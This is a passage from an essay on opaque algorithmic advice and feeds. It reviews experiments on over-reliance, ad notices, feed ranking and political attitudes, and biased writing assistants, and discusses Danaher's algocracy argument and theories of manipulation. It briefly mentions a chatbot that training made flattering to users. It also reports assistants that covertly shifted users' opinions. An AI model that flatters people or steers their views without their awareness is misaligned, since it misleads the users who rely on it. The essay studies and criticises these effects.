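Changing when people see the advice can also reduce over-reliance. For *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, wait for its answer, or ask for it. These participants accepted wrong advice less often than those who saw a recommendation and an explanation straight away, but they liked the designs less. A company that chose the design its users said they preferred would probably choose the one that led to more over-reliance, much as OpenAI's A/B test favoured the flattering chatbot.

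### Notices that explain an advertisement

Most people encounter explanations of software's choices as short notices on a platform. Facebook, for example, has long let users click on an advertisement to learn why they are seeing it. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) tested these notices in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* by running their own advertisements and comparing the targeting they had chosen with the reasons Facebook gave to volunteers.

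The notices were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from basics such as age and location, they listed at most one of the characteristics that the advertiser had selected, usually the one most common among users. If a lender aimed an advertisement at people interested in both football and debt relief, the notice might mention only football. This would be true, but it would omit what the user would most want to know. An advertiser could add a common interest on purpose to get this result.

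In 2020, before proposing the Digital Services Act, the European Commission asked in a public consultation whether people could find out enough about why platforms recommended things to them. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (Ruohonen, 2023) reports 583 answers calling the information insufficient and 58 calling it partly or fully sufficient. People who answer a consultation are likely to be more critical than average, but their complaints were specific. Those who had looked for explanations often found them vague, misleading or too hard to understand.

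Notices have since become more detailed. Article 26 of the DSA requires platforms to let users find out directly from an advertisement which main parameters determined who would see it and, where possible, how to change them. In February 2023, Meta added to its notices information about how people's activity on and off its services may inform the machine-learning models that choose advertisements. Some platforms have also started to say why they recommend certain ordinary posts. *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues, 2025) gives Instagram and LinkedIn as examples.

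These newer notices disclose more about the role of learned models, but they also show how little a notice can explain. In 2018, Facebook knew which characteristics an advertiser had selected and could have listed them all. When a model picks the audience, there may be no such list. The user can read in the notice that their visits to sports websites may have played a part, but cannot test whether they did.

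### Trusting a source with a record

Following advice without understanding the reasons can still be sensible. Most people couldn't explain how a weather forecast works, but they can learn how often it rains when rain is forecast. In the table, someone who accepted everything from the better adviser got 80 answers right, more than she got by using her own judgement without explanations. When she accepted everything from the worse adviser, she got 50 right.

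An observer who sees only that someone always follows an adviser's recommendations cannot tell whether they are relying on its track record or following blindly. If the recommendations got worse, only a person relying on the track record would find out and start to check them.

A system's track record is useful only if it measures what the person cares about. Evidence that the walking app's messages raise the average step count would not show that they make people healthier, or that the woman should walk home on a night when her knee hurts. A feed's record of predicting clicks is even weaker evidence that it gives good advice, because the company is measuring something its users may not want.

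A system can also indicate when its advice is uncertain. Jelte Timmer, a researcher who studied digital lifestyle coaches, describes flight-simulator experiments in *Advice to My Smart Phone*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Pilots worked better with a system that gave this warning. People can act on such a warning even if nobody can explain the advice, provided that the system really is wrong more often when it gives one.

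Timmer still wants explanations. He points out that a friend who tells him to take it easy can say why, but he can't ask a stress monitor how it concluded that he was stressed. If he feels calm when the monitor reports stress, either the monitor is wrong or he has misjudged his own state, and a reason would help him work out which. If he had only the monitor's track record, he would need to know how often it is right when its reading differs from how the user feels, which its overall accuracy does not show.

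Few users seem to collect such evidence for themselves. *Algorithmic Self‐Tracking for Health* (Festic, Latzer and Smirnova, 2021) uses a representative survey from Switzerland, where 41% of internet users tracked their health with apps or devices in 2021. These people were generally not very aware of risks such as inaccurate measurements, and few took precautions. Those who were more aware were only slightly more likely to take them.

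Festic and colleagues mention checking a device against another tool as one precaution, which would matter most for people who differ from the average user. Timmer notes that popular activity trackers tend to underestimate the activity of slow walkers, including people who are pregnant or obese. A tracker could be very accurate overall and still keep prompting a pregnant woman to walk further when she has already walked enough.

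## How much do opaque feeds and assistants change what people do and believe?

A feed can influence people even if they never think of it as advice. Researchers usually measure this influence with something like an A/B test, in which they give randomly chosen groups different feeds and compare what the groups do and believe afterwards.

Many of these experiments report effects in standard deviations. If 100 people stood in order of how much they dislike the opposing party, and their scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would move the person in the middle by about one place, 0.12 by about five, and 0.5 by about nineteen.

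### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which tested whether people pick up emotions from what their friends post. One group saw fewer posts with positive words, and another saw fewer with negative words. Each time someone in these groups opened the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the positive and negative words in what everyone wrote.

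When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote was 0.1 percentage points lower than in their control group, and the share of negative words was 0.04 points higher. When people saw fewer negative posts, their share of negative words was 0.07 points lower than in their control group, and their share of positive words was 0.06 points higher. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest of these changes is about one fewer positive word per person every five weeks. The effect on how much people wrote was easier to see, as those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words.

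Kramer and colleagues conclude that emotions spread through the network, but they measured the words people posted rather than how they felt. A man whose friends all seem gloomy might keep his good news to himself without feeling any worse. The researchers rightly argue that imitation alone can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words, but this kind of tact could explain it.

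The paper caused an outcry within days of publication. The two main complaints, according to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, were that participants had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's terms of service and that no third party had reviewed the ethics of the study. Kramer and colleagues had written that users gave informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Good Authority's *Was the Facebook emotion experiment unethical?* points out that Facebook changed the policy after collecting the data, and that it could have asked for volunteers.

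Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its ethics board had no role because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), the journal's editor-in-chief wrote that the journal follows US rules under which researchers should usually obtain informed consent and let people opt out, but that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to obey them. He did not withdraw the paper, but he was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with those principles.

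*Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* analyses the arguments on both sides and concludes that the dispute was less about the study's effects than about the unequal relationship between scientists and their subjects. This seems right, given how small the effects were. Facebook was already deciding which posts people saw and constantly testing changes to its ranking, so a rule that applies only to published research might lead companies to publish less but experiment just as much.

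### Newest-first feeds in the 2020 election

Later researchers studied people who had agreed to take part. In the largest such project, academics worked with Meta around the 2020 US presidential election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly gave some Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months, while others kept the usual ranked feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

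Showing participants a newest-first feed instead of the ranked one cut the time they spent each day by about a fifth. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American monthly user, and those with the newest-first feed spent 37% more.

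It also changed what they saw. On Facebook, the share of uncivil posts fell by 43%, but political content rose by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%. Even so, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). The experiment was large enough to detect an average effect on affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations.

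Two other experiments in the project had similar results. Removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds cut the political news they saw by more than half and left them knowing less about the news, but did not significantly affect their attitudes. Showing people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics also had no significant effect on their attitudes. The Niskanen Center's podcast page *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* suggests that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization". The results make this more plausible, but they only show what happens when a few people's feeds change for three months.

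### A moving comparison

The ranked feed in this experiment differed from Facebook's usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, while the experiment was running. Some of these made news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment.

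By a rough calculation, the emergency measures could account for a little under half of the gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds. Untrustworthy sources supplied about 2.6% of what people saw on Facebook in the ranked feed and about 4.4% in the newest-first one. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24%, it would have been about 3.4% without them, still lower than the newest-first feed's. This is only an illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the measures did not cover the whole experiment.

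The criticism is less damaging to the finding on attitudes. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer, the two groups' feeds differed less than they would have in an ordinary year. This would have made an effect on attitudes harder to find, but it does not show that there was one.

The original researchers replied in a letter published alongside the critique. They had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. But readers could not tell from this warning that the system had changed during the study, which is what Bagchi and colleagues object to. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the change publicly but that the researchers had not discussed it widely. The researchers had registered their study plans in advance, while Meta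 had no duty to register changes to its ranking.

### Re-ranking feeds from outside

A browser extension lets researchers change a feed without the company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment that did this on X with 1,256 people. The software looked for posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved them up the feed for some participants and down for others. It did not remove any posts, and Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that participants could not notice the re-ranking.

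The researchers asked people to rate how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw less of the hostile material became about two points warmer, and people who saw more became about two points cooler. These changes are small, but American affective polarisation has grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year over the past few decades, so ten days of re-ranking changed people's feelings about as much as they usually change in three years.

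This is good evidence that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. It does not show how much X's own ranking affects those feelings, because the researchers chose the posts most likely to make a difference. It also does not show whether the change would last.

A longer experiment found a similar result. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,386 people who used an extension that covered Facebook, X and Reddit. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers gave each person either the platforms' normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The third showed posts that went against political stereotypes, the fourth showed political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and the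 last added news from reliable sources.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X.

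The number of participants makes the result look more secure than it is. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, and the extension did not work on phone apps. The researchers also planned to test ten main outcomes, and with that many tests, one or two may look significant by chance. However, the result for polarisation agrees with Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, and the extension's limited coverage probably made the effect smaller.

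The effect on polarisation that Stray and colleagues found is also compatible with the 2020 election study by Guess and colleagues, which did not find one. It is slightly smaller than the smallest effect that the 2020 study was designed to detect.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

None of these experiments tested what happens when someone starts using a ranked feed. In the 2020 study, researchers took the ranked feed away from some people who had been using one for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test both starting and stopping because X lets users choose whether their feed is ranked. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay for about seven weeks on either the ranked "For you" feed or the newest-first "Following" feed, assigned at random. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 1,206 had been using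 the newest-first feed before it began.

| Outcome | Newest-first users who stayed | Newest-first users who switched to ranked | Ranked users who stayed | Ranked users who switched to newest-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
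| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the ranking on made people's opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, but turning it off made almost no difference. If turning it off undid the effect of turning it on, opinions should have become about 0.12 standard deviations less conservative, and the group whose ranking was turned off was large enough to show such a change.

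The accounts people follow may explain this asymmetry. Compared with the newest-first feed, the ranked feed showed more posts by political activists (27% against 22%), far fewer by news organisations (11% against 27%), and somewhat more conservative posts. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they went back to newest-first. The researchers found that, after the experiment, these people's newest-first feeds would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched.

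If the same thing happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiment would not have detected it, because participants kept the friends and pages they had already chosen under the influence of the ranked feed.

Another possible explanation is that the two groups of users differed from the start. People who had chosen the newest-first feed were older and better educated on average than those who used the ranked one, and they followed the news more. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences like these, but they accept that people who deliberately avoid a ranked feed may also react differently to it. Ruling this out would require an experiment on people new to X.

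The ranking had no detectable effect on affective polarisation or on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions about current issues can shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer to change. This makes sense because someone who has voted Republican for thirty years may have no settled view of a new criminal case.

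The results are from X in 2023, and the company has since replaced its ranking system. They also don't show that anyone at X intended this effect, since a ranking system can learn to favour one side from users' reactions.

### Writing assistants with a slant

An assistant that suggests how to finish a sentence may influence people even less visibly than a feed, because they adopt its words as their own. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Depending on the side, a person who typed "Social media" might see a suggestion about keeping in touch with friends or one about wasting time.

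People who used a slanted assistant were more likely to argue for the side it was slanted towards. In a survey afterwards, their own stated opinions had also moved towards that side, which suggests that they had not simply accepted suggestions to finish sooner. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later paper by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, extended this to more contested subjects, such as the death penalty. In two experiments with 2,582 people, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and again most people were unaware of the bias and its influence on them. Showing people similar suggestions as ordinary text had less effect than offering them during writing, so the effect doesn't come only from reading new arguments. Perhaps people are more easily persuaded by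 a sentence they have chosen to put in their own post.

Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect, so a label on the assistant may not be enough. An important limit of the experiments is that the researchers measured attitudes soon after the writing task. A person who has just argued against the death penalty may want to sound consistent, and might return to his old view within a week.

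An assistant can also argue openly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because giving money costs people something, unlike moving a slider on a survey. But the ratio doesn't show how large the effect was. If canvassers raised an average of 50 cents a person, an AI that was three times as effective would raise $1.50.

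These results are not directly comparable with those on feeds. A debating system makes a case on one subject to someone who is paying attention. Most posts in a feed are about something else, and many of the political ones contradict each other. So the persuasiveness of a chatbot does not show that feeds are equally persuasive, and the weak results on feeds do not show that assistants are harmless.

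### Why time changes more easily than attitudes

Experiments only partly support the common summary of the research on feeds, that ranking changes how long people spend on a platform but not what they think.

| Experiment | Effect on use | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, ranking turned off | About a fifth less time | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking turned off | 0.06 standard deviations less engagement, which could be chance | None detected |
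| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking turned on | 0.14 standard deviations more engagement | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, but no detectable effect on polarisation |
| Stray and colleagues, alternative rankings | Between 0.37 minutes a day less and 0.32 minutes more, depending on the platform | 0.027 standard deviations less polarised |

The contrast is clearest in the 2020 study. Platforms select their ranking systems for engagement, and engineers have spent years improving them for that purpose, so removing the ranking should reduce engagement. It should have less effect on how people feel about the other party, because nobody had optimised the ranking to change that.

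Switching to newest-first also reordered everything a person saw, but it raised political content only from about 13.5% of the Facebook feed to 15.6%, or about two more posts in every hundred. People also encounter politics on television and in conversations with their families, which the switch didn't change.

Finally, time spent on a platform is easier to measure than attitudes. The platform can record time to the second, while two people who feel the same about the Republicans may rate them 20 and 35 out of 100. This random variation makes small effects on attitudes hard to detect.

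### What a small average can mean

Kramer and colleagues argued that their tiny effects mattered because Facebook is so large. They estimated that even the smallest effect would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. But almost any effect sounds important when multiplied by that many users, including the effect of rainy weather on what people write.

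Scale matters more when many small changes add up to a single decision. If 100 million people vote and a feed persuades one in 500 to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 400,000 votes. That could decide a close election but would not change the result of most others. Small changes add up like this only if the influence pushes in one direction overall. The effect that Gauthier and colleagues found did push in one direction, though they did not find that it changed which party people supported.

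A small average can also hide large effects on a few people. If the gap in warmth between the parties shrinks by an average of 1.5 points, it might have shrunk by 1.5 points for everyone, or by 15 points for one person in ten and not at all for the rest. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, the shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the researchers warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. Detecting a serious effect on, say, one user in a thousand would take a far larger experiment and probably the platform's cooperation.

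### What short experiments miss

When an experiment changes only its participants' feeds, their friends still see the ordinary ranking, and people who write posts still learn from that ranking what gets attention. If a whole platform changed its ranking, writers might change what they post, and politicians might change how they talk. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect their alternative rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, but their experiment could not test this.

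Small effects might also accumulate. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations a year that never faded would add up to 0.6 in twenty years, more than half the size of that rise. But if the effect reached 0.03 in the first few months and then stopped growing, it would explain under 3% of the rise. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect they measured had already levelled off, because earlier work suggests that users take about three months to respond to changes in a platform. The 2020 study could not distinguish an effect that keeps growing from one that levels off, so it can't rule out a large long-term effect.

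### Why sceptics doubt claims of mass control

Sceptics can reply that a possible effect still needs evidence. American polarisation began rising decades before social media existed. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet, such as the elderly. Polarisation did not rise consistently in other countries that adopted the same platforms. None of this rules out an effect, since older people may absorb online politics through television, but it makes feeds unlikely to be the main cause.

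People also see less extreme material than public debate suggests. Stray and colleagues cite growing evidence that most users rarely encounter misleading or untrustworthy content, and say that removing it may therefore have little effect. The YouTube audit suggested that heavy viewers of far-right videos went beyond what the site recommended.

To control what people believe, rather than just influence it, a company would have to know which posts would move which people towards a particular belief, then move them far enough to matter. When Piccardi and colleagues deliberately promoted hostile posts, they shifted feelings by about two points out of 100. The researchers who built slanted writing assistants moved opinions in the direction they chose, but on one subject at a time and among people who had agreed to write about it.

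The sceptics' case is strongest against the claim that feeds created political division or can make people believe anything. Their case against more modest claims is weaker, because Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks of an ordinary commercial feed changed some people's views on a war and a criminal investigation, and which accounts they followed afterwards.

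## What is wrong with being guided by a system nobody can explain?

Someone could object to being guided by software that nobody can explain, even though the walking app may do the woman good and most of the effects that researchers have measured in feeds are small. How serious the objection is depends largely on whether people can refuse the guidance, as the woman can by muting the app but a taxpayer facing an audit can't.

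### When governments rely on the software

Danaher is concerned with governments. He uses the word algocracy for governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. The word comes from Aneesh, who used it in a study of labour migration to distinguish such systems from markets, where prices shape what people do, and from bureaucracies, where laws and regulations do. Danaher thinks algocratic systems can have many good qualities, so he doesn't mean the word as an insult.

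His argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of decision-making procedures.

Danaher uses "legitimacy" to mean the property that gives a public body the right to exercise coercive power over people. He thinks it depends on both results and procedure. Some philosophers think only results matter, but then a court could justify treating witnesses cruelly if this made its verdicts more accurate. Others think only procedure matters, which would let a government justify a respectful process that led to terrible decisions. Danaher therefore concludes only that algocracy threatens legitimacy, since better results might make up for some loss of comprehension.

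He models the argument on the political philosopher David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Suppose that some outcomes of public decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and that some people are better at identifying them. If results are what make decisions legitimate, it seems to follow that these people should have most of the power. Estlund objects that a government must be able to justify its procedures with reasons that the people affected can understand, and the experts may have no such reasons to give. A committee might have an excellent record on pensions but be unable to explain its judgements to pensioners, or even to its own members.

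Danaher replaces the committee with software. A government may adopt the software for a good reason, such as its speed or accuracy, and end up with decisions that nobody can justify to the people they affect.

His first premise needs careful reading, because people accept some decisions made without a reason specific to them. Suppose a tax agency audits one return in fifty, chosen by lottery. Nobody can tell a taxpayer why her return was picked, but she understands the procedure. She can check that everyone had the same chance, or argue that one in fifty is too many. If the agency uses a learned model instead, she can do neither. So legitimacy seems to require that people can examine how the agency chooses, even if it can't give each of them a personal reason.

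The second premise is too broad if it covers every algorithm. A tax agency that used a three-line list of rules could print it on the tax form, and taxpayers might understand it better than an inspector's hunches. Danaher accepts this in principle, but expects secrecy, machine learning and algorithmic ecosystems to prevent most systems from being that easy to understand.

Danaher argues that opacity is still a problem even if the people who commission and program the software hold the real power. They may not understand the system either. If they do, a small group of experts is making decisions that the public can't follow, which is what Estlund objected to.

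### Invisible barbed wire

Morozov's *The Real Privacy Problem* (MIT Technology Review, 2013) describes how a society might get into this position without anyone choosing it. Phones prompt people to behave better, and people go along with this because they want to be slimmer or live longer. Governments use the data to deal with obesity or tax evasion, and no longer have to persuade citizens that their policies are right. Morozov gives the example of an Italian tool that compares people's spending with their declared income to find possible tax cheats.

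He calls the result "invisible barbed wire". It confines people to a life they did not choose and cannot rebuild, but they don't notice because they believe they can go anywhere. He thinks nobody in particular is to blame, since the wire comes from many institutions that each want more data for their own purposes. In his view, people gradually lose the ability to debate public questions because they no longer understand why things happen to them.

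Danaher uses the Amazon warehouse to show how this could happen on a small scale. Warehouses used to keep books with books and furniture with furniture, so workers could find an item by knowing what it was. With chaotic storage, they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public bodies will similarly begin with systems that are easy to follow, then replace them with ones that no human can understand.

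The warehouse example shows that people can come to depend on a system they can't follow, but not that this wrongs them. A worker has little reason to care why a kettle is on shelf 40, while a taxpayer has good reason to care why the agency suspects her. This is why Danaher thinks a rough account of the system's purpose isn't enough for public decisions. He gives no example of a public body that has gone through the whole process he describes, so his argument is better read as a warning about what could happen than as a prediction that it will.

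Morozov's answer is political. In *Our privacy problem is a democracy problem in disguise*, which reprints part of his essay, he wants people to expose the undemocratic side of solving problems with data, even if that sometimes means accepting more risk and inefficiency. Danaher is less willing to accept this trade-off, because tax agencies are often short of staff, tax evasion takes money from public services, and in some fields algorithms have predicted better than human experts.

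### Could software treat minorities more fairly?

Opaque software might also improve the procedure itself. According to Danaher, Zarsky argues that decision-makers have biases they may not be aware of, so relying on computers instead can protect minorities. Zarsky suggests that some of the unease about automation may come from a privileged majority who would rather be judged by people biased in their favour.

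Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, because programmers have to turn a task into instructions, and their biases can affect how they do it. Much can depend on one choice. Suppose 5% of people in both a majority and a minority evade tax, but inspectors audit the minority twice as often, choosing returns at random within each group.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 9,000 | 1,000 |
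| Audits | 900 | 200 |
| Evaders found | 45 | 10 |
| Evaders found as a share of all returns | 0.5% | 1% |
| Evaders found as a share of audits | 5% | 5% |

If programmers train a model on all 10,000 returns and label every unaudited one as honest, it will learn that minority taxpayers are twice as likely to evade tax and will repeat the inspectors' bias. If they train it only on the audited returns, it will learn that the groups are equally likely to evade, and the bias will disappear.

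So Zarsky may be right that automation can make a procedure fairer, but people need some understanding of the system to know whether it has. In this example, they would need to know how the programmers treated the unaudited returns, which the agency could tell them in a sentence. They could do this without understanding the model's parameters.

### Four ways of keeping people involved

Danaher considers four ways of keeping the benefits of these systems while letting people take part, and finds problems with all of them.

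The simplest remedy is human review. Danaher discusses a proposal by Crawford and Schultz to tell people when an automated system has singled them out, show them the evidence and the system's logic, and let them appeal to an impartial judge. He objects that the judge may not be able to understand the system. If only experts can, judges and citizens will have to take the experts' word, and rule by experts (epistocracy) will replace rule by algorithms (algocracy). People already rely on experts to explain many public decisions, but Danaher regards this as a compromise that societies should overcome if they can. He thinks data mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

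He seems too pessimistic about review. Courts hear expert witnesses without letting them decide the verdict, partly because each side can call its own. A reviewer may also be able to settle the case without understanding the software. In a tax audit, an inspector looks at the receipts, and an honest taxpayer can clear her name whatever made the software pick her. The audit still takes up her time and may worry her, but the software doesn't decide whether she owes money. Review is much weaker when there is no such evidence to check. If software predicts that a prisoner will reoffend, a judge can't check whether he will.

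Review also works badly if officials simply agree with the software. In the experiment on choosing healthier ingredients, people accepted wrong advice less often if they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. An agency could ask its officials to do the same.

Danaher next considers improving people's minds with drugs or implants, which he had proposed in an earlier paper as a way to make public decisions more legitimate. If everyone could reason as well as today's experts, experts would have less of an advantage. But he points out that even the cleverest human may be unable to understand a system trained on billions of pieces of data. The technology may also arrive too late or go only to the rich, and people would still have to learn how each system works.

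He thinks the most promising solution may be to limit governments by law to systems that the most capable people can understand, and to bring everyone else up to that level through enhancement. This is an oddly difficult solution. Where a readable model is accurate enough, as Rudin thinks it often is, a government could use that instead, and nobody would need enhancement to understand it.

A third idea, which its supporters call sousveillance, or watching from below, is for citizens to watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them. The inventor Steve Mann hopes people with wearable cameras could answer a bureaucracy with full documentary evidence instead of testimony. Danaher replies that recording devices only collect data and can't make anyone understand a decision that depends on a complex set of algorithms.

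People can learn more by pooling their records than one person can with a camera. The 258 Uber drivers who shared their data helped researchers find out how the company's share of fares had changed, though none of them could see the pricing software. The people subject to a system can therefore find out what it does by watching it, which may be enough to start an argument about whether it should do that.

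Finally, everyone could have a personal algorithm to help them understand the other algorithms. Danaher doubts that individuals could gather as much data as companies and governments hold, and most would depend on experts to build their assistants. He also points to chess, where, in the years before he wrote, teams of humans and computers played better than either alone. The best human players did not make the best partners, because they second-guessed the computer too often. A person with an assistant might likewise do best by deferring to it, which would give her good results without making her a real participant.

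Many people now have such an assistant in the form of a chatbot. It can explain tax law or help someone write an appeal, so it is more useful than Danaher's objections suggest. But it has no access to the tax agency's model, so it can only guess why that model picked her, and the guess may sound convincing.

Some philosophers would say that the assistant is part of the person's mind, in the way that a notebook can be part of someone's memory. Danaher answers that a person who uses a calculator doesn't consciously follow the calculation, and that taking part in public decisions requires conscious understanding. People might gain this understanding by merging with the algorithms, but he considers the idea fanciful. He also doubts that people would remain separate individuals after such a merger, and his argument is about the right of individuals to take part.

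### When hidden influence becomes manipulation

Danaher's argument doesn't apply to the walking app, because the app has no coercive power to justify. If something is wrong with the message at six, it must be the kind of wrong that a friend or a salesman can do to someone.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her.

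This separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, in which the person being influenced knows what is going on. Someone who persuades a woman to walk gives her reasons that she can assess. Threatening to sack her if she takes the bus is coercion, because it leaves her no acceptable alternative. Deception counts as a type of manipulation because it works by planting a false belief.

Only some nudges are manipulative by this definition. A nutrition label gives people information and encourages them to think. Susser and colleagues call moving fruit to eye level "plausibly manipulative" because it works through a bias that customers don't notice. They accept that the benefit might still justify it.

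Susser and colleagues think manipulation always does some harm, because it undermines autonomy, or a person's capacity to make her own decisions. An autonomous person can think through her options and act on her conclusions, and would endorse her reasons if she reflected on them. A manipulated person may pursue an end she didn't choose, or act for a reason that isn't her own. She is harmed in this way even if the manipulator makes her healthier. They imagine someone who has struggled with a bad habit all his life and finds one day that it has vanished. He would be pleased, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed him.

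Their examples show how data can make such influence easier. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. The feelings it listed included "stressed", "anxious" and "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at teenagers.

Susser and colleagues also imagine a psychiatrist whose advertisements reach people suspected of having depression only at the times of day when they feel worst. They would condemn this as manipulative, but would not condemn an ordinary advertisement on a health website that gives the psychiatrist's contact details.

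The message at six is harder to classify. The woman can see it and knows what it is meant to get her to do, so it isn't covert in the ordinary sense, but its timing might be. If the model has learned that she gives in most easily when she is tired and feels guilty, the app is exploiting a weakness she may never discover.

But perhaps nobody intended this. The engineers wanted more steps, and the software found the weakness by trial and error, much as OpenAI's training produced a flattering chatbot that nobody had asked for. If manipulation requires someone who intends to exploit the weakness, the woman has not been manipulated, although the effect on her is the same. We could instead hold a company responsible for what its software learns to exploit, at least once it has had a chance to find out. This seems better, because otherwise a company could avoid the charge of manipulation by not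 checking what its software does.

Opacity and manipulation are therefore different complaints. The canteen manager can explain exactly why he moved the fruit, and may still be manipulating his customers. An app may openly give advice that nobody can explain, without exploiting any weakness in its users.

### Can someone be manipulated and still be autonomous?

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that people can be manipulated without becoming less autonomous. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have shaped those goals, and prompts users to reconsider them. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends and starts training for a triathlon. She has thought about these choices and fully endorses them, so she is autonomous by the usual tests. But Klenk and Hancock think the app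 has too much power over her, and that she seems manipulated.

The example isn't decisive. Cordula knows what the app is for and uses it for that purpose, so the app may not be manipulating her by Susser and colleagues' definition. A reader troubled by her story might be worried about dependence, or about her friends.

Klenk and Hancock conclude from it, more usefully, that researchers should test whether online technology reduces people's autonomy instead of inferring it from the word "manipulation". The experiments on feeds don't show whether it does, because they measured attitudes and time spent. Someone's attitudes could change a great deal for reasons she endorses, and software could exploit her weaknesses every day while hardly changing them.

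### Who may interfere with a decision?

Lanzing (2018), in *"Strongly Recommended"*, applies a different idea, decisional privacy, to self-tracking devices such as Fitbits. Decisional privacy is protection from unwanted interference in a person's decisions, including comments and steering by people she would not reasonably expect to be involved. For example, a woman's partner may offer opinions on how she raises her children, but her boss should not. Informational privacy, by contrast, is control over who has access to facts about a person.

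Lanzing argues that hypernudges can violate users' privacy over both their data and their decisions, and that each violation makes the other easier. The data a device collects help it influence the user's next decision, and that decision gives it more data. The user might have agreed to the collection without expecting the influence.

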